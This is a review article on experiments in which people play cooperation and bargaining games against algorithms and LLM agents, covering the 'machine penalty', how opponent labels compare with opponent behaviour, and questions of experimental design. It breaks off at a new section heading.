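# How people play strategic games against algorithms and AI agents: the experimental evidence

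## The games, the computer players and how the experiments are built

Economists and psychologists study cooperation, fairness and strategic thinking by having people play games for money. A game here is a set of rules under which each player's earnings depend on their own choices and those of the other players. Usually every player is a person, but for more than fifty years researchers have also given one or more of the places to a computer player, meaning any program that makes one participant's moves. The program may be a one-line rule or a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can hold a conversation as well as choose a move. *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (March, 2019) collected 90 such experiments, going back to 1967. Researchers began using LLMs as opponents in about 2023.

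Most early experimenters used programs to control how one player behaved so they could study the other, and had little interest in the machines themselves. Much of the evidence on how people treat machine opponents therefore comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

### Four games and what people do in them

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, used these payoffs, in points worth a tenth of a penny:

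| | Player B cooperates | Player B defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player A cooperates | A gets 90, B gets 90 | A gets 0, B gets 120 |
| Player A defects | A gets 120, B gets 0 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

A player earns more by defecting whether the other player cooperates (120 instead of 90) or defects (40 instead of 0). But if both defect, each earns 40, when each could have earned 90 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

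Repeating the game changes the prediction. Economists call one whole repeated game against the same opponent a supergame. Suppose that after each round another follows with a fixed probability δ, the continuation probability, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then always defects. A player who keeps cooperating expects 90/(1 − δ) points in total. One who defects at once gets 120 now and 40 in every later round, for an expected total of 120 + 40δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 0.375 or higher.

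Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however, and a player who opens by cooperating may meet a defector and earn nothing in that round. Blonski and coauthors had earlier derived a stricter threshold for δ that accounts for this risk. Let g be the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator and l the loss from cooperating alone, both as fractions of the 50 points that separate mutual cooperation from mutual defection. Here g is 0.6 and l is 0.8, so the threshold, (g + l)/(1 + g + l), is 0.583. People's choices match it only loosely. In the 2024 paper's online experiment, with 1,847 participants, people playing one another cooperated more as δ rose from 0.4 to 0.55 to 0.85, but a significant share cooperated even at 0.4 and 0.55, both below the threshold.

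The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), members of groups of four contribute to a common pool, which is multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among them. If each member starts with 10 tokens and all four contribute everything, each ends with 16. If one member keeps all 10 tokens while the other three contribute everything, that member ends with 22 and the others with 12. Each token returns only 0.4 of a token to the person who contributes it, so in a single round a player who cares only about money should contribute nothing, whatever the others do. People in laboratory groups do contribute, and economists have long argued about why.

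In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, offers a split of a sum, say £10. The responder either accepts, and both collect their shares, or rejects, and both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept even 10 pence, and a proposer who knows this should offer no more. This prediction is the subgame-perfect equilibrium, found by reasoning backward from the last move and assuming that every player maximises money at each step. Nash equilibrium allows more outcomes. For example, a responder who will refuse anything under £4 and a proposer who therefore offers £4 are also in Nash equilibrium. Subgame perfection excludes this outcome because a responder who maximises money would not carry out the threat to refuse.

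In a 2004 meta-analysis of 75 ultimatum game results from 37 papers, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average. Responders rejected 16% of offers, and rejected small shares more often than large ones.

In the trust game, a sender starts with, for example, £10 and may pass any part of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples what the sender passes, and the receiver decides how much to give back. If the sender passes everything, the receiver holds £30 and could return £15, which leaves both better off. Backward reasoning predicts that the receiver will return nothing and that the sender, expecting this, will pass nothing. When both players are people, senders commonly pass something and receivers commonly return some of it. Many experimenters also use the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has no say.

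It is harder to establish why people depart from equilibrium, because several causes can lead to the same choice. Someone may contribute to a public good because of social preferences, meaning that they care about fairness or other people's payoffs as well as their own money. They may hope to encourage others to contribute, or they may have misread the instructions. Players also face strategic uncertainty, which means they don't know what the others will do. A computer player lets the experimenter remove some of these causes. If participants know the program's rule, they don't have to guess what it will do, and if nobody receives its earnings, they have little reason to be generous or envious.

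### Kinds of computer player

The simplest programs follow a fixed rule. Some always cooperate, or cooperate with a set probability. Others respond to the person's moves. The best known of these, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the person's previous move.

About half of the experiments in March's review used a program that plays an equilibrium strategy. In a market where sellers post prices, the program can simply be a buyer that accepts any price below its valuation. Such programs are not necessarily good at beating people. In a game like matching pennies, a program that mixes its two moves in equilibrium proportions earns the same on average however badly the person plays.

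A human-mimicking algorithm takes its moves from records of people playing the same game. Some experimenters replay one past participant's whole sequence of choices, and others sample from the choices of many. Blonski and colleagues built a more responsive program, which picks one person from the sessions between humans at the start of each supergame. In every round, it samples from what that person did after the same history of moves. If that person never faced that history, the program matches on part of it or, in rare cases, uses other people's choices.

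Learning programs change their behaviour during the session. In one standard model, fictitious play, the program picks the move that would do best if the opponent kept choosing each move as often as in the past. An optimiser is a program designed or trained to earn as much as possible for itself, and it may stop learning before the first participant plays. Blonski and colleagues trained theirs against their own human-mimicking algorithm, using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with the payoff as the reward. Its move depends on what both players did in the previous round and in the first round, which makes 16 combinations, plus a separate state for the opening. After training, it opened with cooperation exactly where the 0.583 threshold predicts, although the threshold was not built into it.

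Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, trained a less thorough optimiser on about 104,000 actions by 206 pairs of people. They gave more weight to choices that had turned out well, but kept its play close to ordinary human play to keep it plausible. They told participants that it was an AI trained to play optimally, which is accurate about its training objective but is little evidence of how strong an opponent it was.

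An experimenter who uses an LLM usually has no written strategy for it and has to infer one from its moves. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), a laboratory experiment with 234 people, participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2. The model opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten supergames and rarely defected first. Tit-for-tat described its play best, but the model punished a participant's defection for longer than people do. Results with one LLM may not carry over to another. In earlier work cited in the paper, GPT-4 was unforgiving after a single defection and did not adjust its play to the continuation probability.

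### Separating the label from the behaviour

The obvious experiment compares how much people cooperate when one group plays among themselves and another plays a program, but it can't separate the effect of the opponent being a machine from the effect of how the program plays. Suppose the first group cooperates in 60% of rounds and the second in 45%. The second group may have cooperated less because the opponent was a machine, or because the program defected at a bad moment and people responded as they would have to anyone. The second explanation is a serious one because a single odd move in a repeated game can start a run of retaliation.

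Researchers use the term "machine penalty" for the possibility that people cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine than with one they believe to be human. Measuring it requires isolating the label effect, the change in behaviour that comes only from being told that the opponent is a machine, with the opponent's moves held constant. Makovi and colleagues filled every group with people and falsely told some of them that their partners were machines, so a program's style of play could not explain a gap in cooperation. However, the moves stay constant only at the start. If everyone in a group believes the others are machines and gives a little less, everyone also sees the others giving less. A gap measured over many rounds therefore includes both the initial reluctance and its effects on later rounds.

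*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) that varied both whether participants played a person or a bot and whether they were told the truth about which it was. The bots were better than people at eliciting cooperation, but disclosing that they were bots removed this advantage. If the experiment had compared only honestly labelled people and bots, the two effects might have cancelled out and shown no difference.

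Other designs do not deceive participants. Blonski and colleagues assigned participants to a human opponent, a human-mimicking algorithm or an optimiser, and told them truthfully which one they faced. The first two opponents have different labels but behave roughly alike. The match is imperfect because the program can only copy what people did to other people, and participants who defect more against a machine soon create histories of play for which it has little data. The two algorithms differ in both description and behaviour, so lower cooperation against the optimiser could come from its play or from the words "profit-maximizing".

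Ferraz and Houf went furthest in separating the effect of an opponent's description from the effect of its behaviour without deceiving participants. Their 1,395 participants played 30 rounds of an auction in which both bidders pay their final bids but only the higher bidder wins the prize of 100 points. The opponent was a person, an AI trained to imitate people or the optimiser. Participants read that they faced one of these for certain, or one of two with equal chances, or simply "an AI" or "an opponent". Each opponent appeared under several true descriptions, so a regression could estimate the two effects separately. When participants faced a human and had no information about their opponent, the median price was 56.2 points. Mentioning a human as the possible opponent raised it by 6.7 points, and mentioning the optimiser lowered it by 8.8. The label "an AI" had no detectable effect. Actually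 facing either program lowered the price by 9.3 points, whatever the description.

Both causes therefore have an effect, and in this game the effects are similar in size. The estimates rest on the simplifying assumption that a description carries the same weight whether it named an opponent for certain or as an even chance. Bids changed in response to a statement of what the machine was for, not to the plain label. This also matters for older work, because it shows that "machine" is too coarse a category.

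### What participants know, who gets the money and whether anyone lies

March found that most experimenters described the program's strategy to participants in detail. Others gave only a hint, for instance that the program would "make as much money as possible for itself", and some said only that there was a program. Participants who know the program's rule can calculate how to respond, instead of guessing as they would with a human stranger. If they then play closer to equilibrium, being told that they face a computer, the program's moves and the knowledge of its rule could each explain the change. March adds that participants may take the described strategy for the right way to play and copy it. In an influential public goods experiment, Houser and Kurzban (2002) announced each round what the computer players would contribute before participants chose, which turned a simultaneous game into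 a sequential one.

A less visible choice is what to do with the machine's earnings, since a program has no use for money, and whether to tell participants. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviewed the instructions of 160 studies. In two studies the money went to the program's developer, and in seven it went to some other person. Fourteen told participants that the machine itself earned the money, and five that nobody did. The instructions for the other 132 didn't mention what happened to it.

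The omission matters, as the same researchers showed in an online experiment with 1,198 Americans. Participants chose between pairs of payoffs, one better for themselves and one kinder to the other side. They took the kinder option in 30% of choices when the other side was a person, and in about 24% when it was a machine whose earnings went to a real person. They took it in 13% when the machine kept the money, 9% when nobody got it, and 14% when the instructions didn't say who got it. Participants who are told nothing about the money thus behave much as if no person will receive it. Most published comparisons of human and machine partners therefore also compare a partner who gets paid with one who, as far as participants can tell, does not.

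Disciplines also differ over lying to participants. Experimental economists have a norm against it, partly because people who expect to be lied to may stop believing the instructions. *What is considered deception in experimental economics?* (Charness, Samek and van de Ven, 2021) describes a consensus that experimenters may not give false information, though it is less clear when they may leave information out. The norm rules out telling people that their human partners are machines, which would be the most direct way to isolate the effect of the label. Economists have therefore had to rely on algorithms that mimic human play and on designs like that of Ferraz and Houf.

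### What the reviews concluded

March's review is still the main survey of the older evidence. March searched the Web of Science database for papers that combined the word "experiment" with terms such as "computerized players" or "robot", then followed their references and the later papers that cited them. The review includes only experiments that involved real strategic interdependence, rested on economic theory and avoided deception. The rule against deception excluded studies in which people unknowingly played programs. The journal version, *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence* (March, 2021), is larger and covers the roughly 160 studies whose instructions von Schenk and colleagues later sorted.

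Economists gave five kinds of reasons for using computer players. In 31 of the 90 studies, the program mainly reduced noise by keeping one side's behaviour fixed. In 22, it acted as a particular type of opponent that a theory required, such as a stubborn bargainer. Another 18 used programs to remove strategic uncertainty, usually by having them play an equilibrium strategy that the experimenters explained in full. The rest aimed to exclude social preferences or, in a newer line of work, to study human-machine interaction for its own sake.

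March highlights four findings. First, people often change their behaviour when a computer player replaces a human one. Second, they generally act more selfishly and more rationally, meaning closer to the equilibrium prediction. In public goods games, for example, they contributed about half as much to groups with computer players. Third, they often learn to exploit the program by predicting what it will do, even when it adapts to them and they know little about it beforehand. Fourth, this ability has limits. Sophisticated trading algorithms outperformed people in some experimental markets, and in an oligopoly game people beat several learning programs but could not beat a simple one that imitates.

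These findings are better treated as hypotheses than as settled results. Only 54 of the 90 studies compared play with and without computer players, and few set out to learn how people respond to machines. The second finding also combines selfish play with equilibrium play, and in many of the games these are the same move. Contributing nothing to a public good is both the selfish choice and the equilibrium choice, and so is accepting 10 pence in an ultimatum game. Testing whether a machine opponent makes people greedier or makes them think more clearly requires games in which the two lead to different moves. The first finding does not always hold either. In several auction experiments that removed strategic uncertainty, people bid much as they did against other people.

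*We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2022) is a broader review of 138 experiments from many disciplines, with machines as advisers and decision-makers as well as opponents. It reports much the same pattern, with people behaving more rationally towards automated agents and responding to them with less emotion and less social feeling, though the agent's design may reduce these differences. The two reviews draw partly on the same experiments, so their agreement offers some support for the pattern but not independent confirmation. Both also predate the experiments with LLMs, which can make promises to the people they play and whose strategy no experimenter can fully describe in advance.

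## Whether people cooperate less with a machine

Since March's first review, several teams have directly measured how much less people cooperate with machines than with humans, most of them in online experiments. Their estimates range from zero to about 40 percentage points. Much of this variation comes from the choice of game and from how many of their fellow players the participants believed were machines.

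The most detailed evidence that people cooperate less with machines comes from *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), which reports nine experiments with 1,975 Americans in 2019 and 2020. Each participant played one game, once, for a bonus of up to $2. The researchers told participants, truthfully, that their partner was either another participant or "artificial intelligence software that makes its own choices". In the first four experiments they added that the AI was being developed to be sensitive to outcomes much as people are. The AI was in fact a simple algorithm that mimicked people by cooperating as often as they had with one another in the same game.

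The trust game was a reduced version with two choices for each player. The first mover could stop, leaving both players with 30 points, or let the second mover decide. The second mover could then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first mover with nothing. The prisoner's dilemma used the same payoffs. Each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 100 and the other got nothing.

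Two other games gave players different incentives to defect. In Chicken, both players get nothing if they both defect, but a lone cooperator gets 20, so a player who expects the other to defect earns more by cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, each player gets 100 if both cooperate, a defector gets 50 whatever the other player does, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. A player who expects the other to cooperate therefore earns more by cooperating too.

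| Game and role | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first mover | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second mover | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

The gap is by far the largest among second movers in the trust game. They knew that the first mover had already trusted them, so sharing carried no risk, and less than half as many shared with the AI as with a person. The gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, about 13 points each, are much less certain. Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction as evidence, and got p-values of 0.028 and 0.025. On the more usual two-tailed test, both results would narrowly miss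 the 5% threshold, while the trust game result would still pass easily.

### Distrust or exploitation

People may defect in the prisoner's dilemma because they expect the other player to defect and want to avoid ending up with nothing, or because they expect cooperation and want the 100 points. The choice alone doesn't show which, so Karpus and colleagues also asked participants to predict the other player's move. If the machine penalty comes from distrust, people should predict cooperation less often from an AI than from a human. If it comes from exploitation, they should predict cooperation about as often from either, but those who predict it should defect more often against the AI.

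The results are consistent with people exploiting an AI they expect to cooperate. Participants' predictions of whether their partner would cooperate did not differ significantly between human and AI partners in any of the four games. Among participants who expected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with the AI. In Chicken, the figures were 73% and 57%.

The paper's counts show that, among participants who expected their partner to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, about the same share cooperated with a person (7 of 41) as with the AI (8 of 49). Somewhat fewer people expected the AI to cooperate than expected a person to, but this explains little of the gap in cooperation. If expectations had been the same for both partners, and people had otherwise acted as they did, cooperation with the AI would have been about 38% instead of 36%.

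These predictions are imperfect evidence because the researchers didn't pay participants for accuracy. Someone who defects against a person might claim, as an excuse, to have expected defection, but feel no need for an excuse after defecting against a machine. That would make people look more exploitative towards machines than they are. This is less of a problem in the trust game, because second movers knew their partner had cooperated before they chose.

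The ninth experiment used a new game, Reciprocity, to test the same thing more strictly. The first player either stops or continues. If the first player continues, the second player either stops or passes the decision back, a risk that cannot earn the second player anything extra. The first player then either splits $2 equally or keeps all of it. Most people continued at the first step, 86% with a person and 91% with the AI, which makes sense only if they expected kindness in return. At the last step, 43% of those playing with a person split the money, compared with 22% of those playing with the AI. Only about 50 people in each group got that far, but the difference would be significant in a two-tailed test.

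In four further experiments, Karpus and colleagues changed the description of the AI. Some participants read nothing about how it reasoned, and others read that its earnings would go to an institution it represented. Second movers in the trust game still exploited the AI in both cases, but more people cooperated with it in Chicken than in the earlier experiments. The researchers attributed this increase partly to weaker exploitation and partly to a general rise in caution and cooperativeness during the COVID-19 pandemic. They could not separate these explanations directly because they ran no new groups with human partners in these two games.

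Almost half of the 5,618 people who logged in for the nine experiments failed a comprehension test and never played. The results therefore come from people who understood the payoffs, so confusion about the rules is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Later tests with pairs

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. They translated the original instructions, kept the stakes comparable and compared the results with those of 604 Americans who had played both games in 2019. The Japanese participants cooperated about equally with humans and the AI, although the researchers had predicted that they too would exploit the AI, perhaps less than the Americans did. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Japanese cooperation rates with the two kinds of partner were 41%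 and 42%, while the American rates were 49% with humans and 36% with the AI.

The prisoner's dilemma results alone do not establish a difference between the countries. With about 100 people in each group, a difference of about 13 points between the two gaps could easily arise by chance. The trust game is better evidence, because the American gap was 41 points and the Japanese participants again showed none. But the samples came from different recruitment platforms and were collected two years apart, with the start of the pandemic in between. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the machine penalty as a fixed feature of human psychology, since nearly all the other evidence comes from North America and Europe.

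Other teams found smaller gaps with Western participants. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) had 402 people play the prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as either humans or AI bots, and as male, female, non-binary or without a gender. Participants cooperated with 52% of the partners labelled human and 49% of those labelled AI, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.138).

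Participants also predicted what their partner would do, and these predictions show two opposite changes behind this near-equality. People who defected against a supposed human expected cooperation 29.5% of the time, compared with 40.6% against a supposed AI. Multiplying these shares by the defection rates shows that exploitation, or defecting while expecting cooperation, rose from about 14% of all choices with humans to 21% with AI. Defection by people who expected defection fell from about 34% to 30%. Participants took advantage of the AI more often but feared it less, and the two changes partly cancelled out.

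The gender labels had a much larger effect than the AI label. Participants cooperated with 59% of partners labelled female and 40% of those labelled male. Among partners labelled female, they cooperated with 62% of humans and 55% of AI agents, but among those labelled male the rates were nearly the same (39% for humans and 40% for AI agents). The average machine penalty in this experiment therefore depends on the genders assigned to the human and AI partners.

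Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied an LLM that decides on behalf of a real person. Their 2,905 participants, recruited in the United Kingdom, played five one-shot games in which ChatGPT could take over one player's decision, using moves the researchers had collected beforehand from its 30 January 2023 version. The person it replaced still received the money. In four of the six treatments, participants knew when ChatGPT was deciding, and they made separate choices for playing against ChatGPT and against the person.

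| Decision | Human partner | ChatGPT deciding for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Trusted the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Returned to a trusting partner, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Offered in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Chose the most popular of five planets when trying to match the partner | 69% | 60% |

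All these differences are statistically reliable, since more than 1,900 people made both decisions. But the design may have enlarged them, because asking the same person what they would do with a human and then with an AI invites them to think the two answers should differ.

Distrust seems to explain this penalty better than it explains the one Karpus and colleagues found. Participants rated ChatGPT as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people. They were also less willing to trust it in the trust game and to cooperate with it in the Stag Hunt, the two decisions where defecting makes sense only if you expect your partner not to cooperate. By contrast, trustees returned only 8% less when ChatGPT had made the trusting decision, a small drop compared with the collapse among second movers in the American trust game. One plausible reason is that the money they returned went to a person.

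Participants were partly wrong to be pessimistic about ChatGPT. It always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt, so participants who defected in the Stag Hunt earned less than they would have by cooperating. In the trust game, though, it tended to return little, so senders were right to be wary. The penalty was not significantly smaller among people who had used ChatGPT before, or when people could adjust its decisions to their own preferences.

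In the remaining treatments, participants could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT had made the decision. They knew the other player could delegate the decision to ChatGPT, and most expected others to do so, yet they behaved as they did towards players they knew were human. An index of how the decisions affected earnings was 0.71 in these treatments, compared with 0.69 for known humans and 0.65 for ChatGPT. Dvorak and colleagues conclude that people treat an unidentified partner as human. Their result resembles that of Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, whose bots lost their advantage once participants knew they were bots.

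### Groups with machine members

In a group, a participant may face several machines or only one among several people. Makovi and colleagues ran the largest experiment on groups, in which 1,988 Americans played 20 rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens a round. The researchers told some participants, falsely, that their three partners were "computer programs that make decisions".

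In the baseline version, participants saw only the total contribution after each round. Those who believed that all their partners were machines contributed between 2.4 and 4.0 tokens less per round (the 95% confidence interval), or roughly 16% of the tokens available to them. When participants could see each member's contribution, the gap was between 1.5 and 5.8 tokens. Showing individual contributions therefore did not remove the gap, and the estimates are too imprecise to tell whether it changed the gap's size.

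The researchers then let participants reward or punish one another after each round. In one version, a player could pay 4 tokens to give another player 12. In another, a player could pay 4 to take 12 away. In the final version, players could choose either option for each partner.

| What participants could do after each round | Machine penalty, in tokens out of 20 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
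| See the group total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each member's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See contributions and reward | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See contributions and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See contributions and either reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Allowing only rewards or only punishments raised contributions in both kinds of group, but participants still contributed less when they believed their partners were machines. When both were allowed, that gap was no longer detectable. Compared with allowing only one, allowing both raised contributions by 1.8 tokens among participants who believed their partners were machines and lowered them by 1.0 token among those who believed their partners were human, though the decrease could be due to chance. More than a third of the narrowing may therefore have come from participants cooperating less with partners they believed were human.

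Makovi and colleagues looked for the mechanism after seeing the data, and they present their account as exploratory. When only rewards were available, participants who believed they were playing machines tended to cut their contributions after receiving two or three rewards, as if to see how little they could give and still be rewarded. Participants who believed they were playing people kept their contributions steady. When punishment was also available, those who believed they were playing machines no longer made these cuts. Players used only 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish, so if this account is right, the threat of punishment mattered more than the punishments themselves. The researchers recruited for different conditions on different days and treated this as random assignment, so the samples may have differed in other ways.

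They also ran some baseline groups in which participants believed that only one or two of their partners were machines. Contributions in these groups were no different from those in groups that participants believed were all human. This comparison was also exploratory, but a separate experiment has since produced results consistent with it.

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people and one bot in each group, and told some groups that the fourth member was a human and others that it was an AI. The 236 participants played ten rounds, with 100 tokens a round, and saw only group totals. The bot always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's previous average. Contributions fell from 40–50 tokens to 30–40, as they usually do in this game. Groups told the bot was an AI contributed 0.4 tokens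 less than groups told it was a human, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more.

A difference that is not statistically significant may only mean that the experiment was too small. The researchers also ran an equivalence test, a test of whether the data can rule out any effect above a chosen size. It ruled out effects larger than 5 tokens in either direction, although they had not preregistered the test or its threshold. The null result contradicted their prediction that the AI label would reduce cooperation. The label also made no detectable difference in a single prisoner's dilemma that participants played afterwards with a member of their group.

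If one machine among three partners had a third of the effect of three machines, the penalty that Makovi and colleagues found would imply a drop of about 5% of the endowment. The interval barely excludes a drop that large. It may also be too narrow, because the statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between groups, whose members influence one another.

A more serious limitation is that whether the bot gave all 100 tokens every round or none also made no significant difference to what the others gave. If participants barely noticed such a large difference in the bot's behaviour, they had little reason to care about its label. Mutzner and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that showing only totals hides each member's actions and so weakens the effect of who the members are. They also argue that a human majority may protect cooperation.

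### When other people may be using AI

A partner can also be a person who takes advice from a machine. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, tested whether this possibility alone affects how people play. In April 2026 they recruited 241 people from the University of Bonn's participant pool for two one-shot games in groups of four. The main comparison involved 161 participants who were not allowed to use AI. Half learned that everyone else in their group was also not allowed to use it, and half learned that some of the others might be using it.

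In the public goods game, participants who knew that nobody could use AI contributed an average of 9.53 of their 20 tokens. Those whose partners might use it contributed 7.39, or 22% less. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sample was fairly small and the p-value was 0.042 in a one-sided test. Participants expected others to contribute almost the same amount in both conditions (7.79 and 7.28 tokens). Those whose partners might use AI also thought that others would consider a smaller contribution appropriate, and they felt less close to their group members.

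The second game was a weakest-link game, in which members put hours into a joint project and everyone's return depended on whoever put in the least. Members earned the most by matching the lowest effort they expected from the others, so nobody gained by undercutting the group. The researchers had predicted that AI advice would raise effort by making partners seem more reliable. Effort instead fell from 12.62 to 10.4 hours out of 20, and in this game participants did expect less of one another. As in Dvorak and colleagues' results, pessimism about others could lower cooperation even when there was no gain from exploiting them.

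Whether the pessimism was justified depends on the model. Atella-Suri and Kube posed the games to two chatbots 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant advised contributing nothing in the public goods game in 95 runs and putting no effort into the weakest-link game in 81. Gemini 3 Fast advised contributing nothing in the public goods game in 43 runs and everything in 54, and it advised full effort in the weakest-link game in 95.

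The fall in contributions is hard to reconcile with the finding that people treat a partner who may or may not be ChatGPT as they would a human. Participants in the British experiment took both roles and could delegate to ChatGPT themselves, whereas those in Bonn faced a ban that did not apply to everyone. The Bonn participants may have contributed less partly because the rules were unequal. Neither experiment varied whether the rules were equal, and the Bonn result needs a larger replication before much can be concluded from it.

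### Which designs show a gap

The table compares the main estimates. The percentages are cooperation rates in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

| Experiment | Supposed machines | With humans | With machines, or difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpus and colleagues, United States | The only partner | 49% | 36% |
| Karpus and colleagues, Japan | The only partner | 41–42% | 41–42% |
| Dvorak and colleagues | ChatGPT deciding for the only partner | 56% | 49% |
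| Bazazi and colleagues | The only partner | 52% | 49% |
| Makovi and colleagues, totals shown | All three partners | – | 2.4 to 4.0 tokens lower, out of 20 |
| Makovi and colleagues, totals shown | One or two of three partners | – | No difference detected |
| Mutzner and colleagues | One of three partners | – | 0.4 tokens lower, out of 100 |

The penalty appears clearly in groups where all the other members are supposedly machines, but disappears when at least one other member is human. In a mixed group, contributions also benefit a person, so participants can't withhold money from the machine without withholding it from that person too. This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that the penalty depends on seeing individual moves, because Makovi and colleagues found the penalty when participants saw only totals. Visibility could still matter in mixed groups. Neither team showed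 participants what a single machine among people contributed, so that is the obvious next test.

In two-player games, the gap is widest when a player already knows that the partner has cooperated and can safely profit from it, as second movers could in the trust game. It is smaller when both players choose at once. In the prisoner's dilemma with Western participants, the gap was 7 and 3 points in the two larger samples, compared with 13 in the original experiment. A gap of less than 10 points is therefore a better guess for that game than one as large as in the trust game.

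The evidence is less clear on whether the gap disappears when players have nothing to gain by defecting. Karpus and colleagues found no significant difference in the Stag Hunt, and took this as evidence that people were not simply trying to beat the machine. But in their experiment, 86% cooperated with humans and 80% with machines. Dvorak and colleagues found the same 6-point gap with over nine times as many people, and theirs was significant, so the original experiment may have been too small to detect it.

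People cooperate less with a machine than with a human even when they meet a partner only once. It is harder to tell whether repetition widens this gap, because none of these experiments compared single and repeated play of the same game. Conversation may also affect the gap. In Anwar and Georgalos's repeated prisoner's dilemma, participants could chat with GPT-5.2, and at the start they cooperated with it about as much as humans did with each other.

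## Why people treat machine partners differently

People may cooperate less with a machine because of how it plays, because nobody loses money when they exploit it, or because they don't think it has feelings. Most experiments can't separate these causes, since a typical computer player differs from a human in all three respects. A few researchers have varied one of them at a time.

### The machine's play and its description

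Blonski and colleagues had people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against another person, an algorithm that mimicked humans, or an optimiser. In training, the optimiser began by choosing moves at random, kept a running estimate of what each move would eventually earn in each situation, and gradually favoured moves with higher estimates. The researchers tried versions with different amounts of memory and kept the one that earned the most.

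Each participant played ten supergames. The researchers set aside the first three as practice and looked mainly at the opening move, which people make before the opponent has done anything in that supergame.

| Continuation probability | Opened with cooperation against a person | Against the mimicking algorithm | Against the optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.55 | 53% | 30% | 8% |
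| 0.85 | 77% | 65% | 57% |

The mimicking algorithm opened with cooperation about as often as people did, so an unfriendly first move can't explain why people cooperated with it 11 to 23 points less often. Bad experiences later in a supergame could have made people warier in the next one, but most of the gap was there from the beginning. In a trend line fitted to all ten supergames, the gap starts at about 12 points and grows by about 0.6 of a point with each supergame. Simply describing the opponent as an algorithm that mimics people therefore seems to lower cooperation.

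How the machine played also mattered. At the two lower continuation probabilities, the optimiser always opened by defecting. More than half of the participants cooperated with it in the first round of their first supergame, but cooperation fell sharply in the second supergame and was close to zero by the tenth.

At 0.85 the optimiser always opened by cooperating, yet people still cooperated with it less than with one another. Blonski and colleagues conclude that playing against an algorithm reduced people's cooperation more than its cooperative play increased it. Their payoff figures suggest a simpler reason. Participants earned an average of 87 points a round against the optimiser, which earned 56. These averages and the cooperation rates imply that participants defected while the optimiser cooperated in more than a quarter of all rounds, and that participants earned about as much when they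 defected as when they cooperated. Even someone with no dislike of machines had little financial reason to cooperate with such a forgiving opponent. The comparison with the mimicking algorithm is therefore better evidence of a label effect.

In the same experiment, people's choices were closer to theory when they played machines. The 0.583 threshold is the lowest δ at which cooperation is worth the risk. It assumes a player thinks the opponent is equally likely to always defect or to cooperate until someone defects. Against the cooperative opponent, cooperating in the same way earns 90/(1 − δ) points and always defecting earns 120 + 40δ/(1 − δ). Against the defector, the two strategies earn 40δ/(1 − δ) and 40/(1 − δ), respectively. Averaged over both opponents, cooperating does at least as well when 50/(1 − δ) is at least 120, or when δ is at least 7/12 (about 0.583).

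If this risk alone determined what people do, cooperation would be equally low at 0.4 and 0.55 and much higher at 0.85. Between people, it rose by 12 points from 0.4 to 0.55, and at 0.85 it was 29 points above the average of the two lower settings. The corresponding changes were 4 and 37 points against the mimicking algorithm, and −2 and 48 points against the optimiser. Only the 48-point increase was significantly larger than the corresponding increase between people. Since the optimiser followed the threshold exactly, participants could have come close to the theory's prediction just by learning to copy its opening move.

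The label effect in this experiment still has more than one possible cause. The researchers kept the algorithms' earnings, but the instructions didn't say what happened to that money, so participants had no reason to think that defecting against an algorithm cost anyone anything.

### Whether anyone loses money

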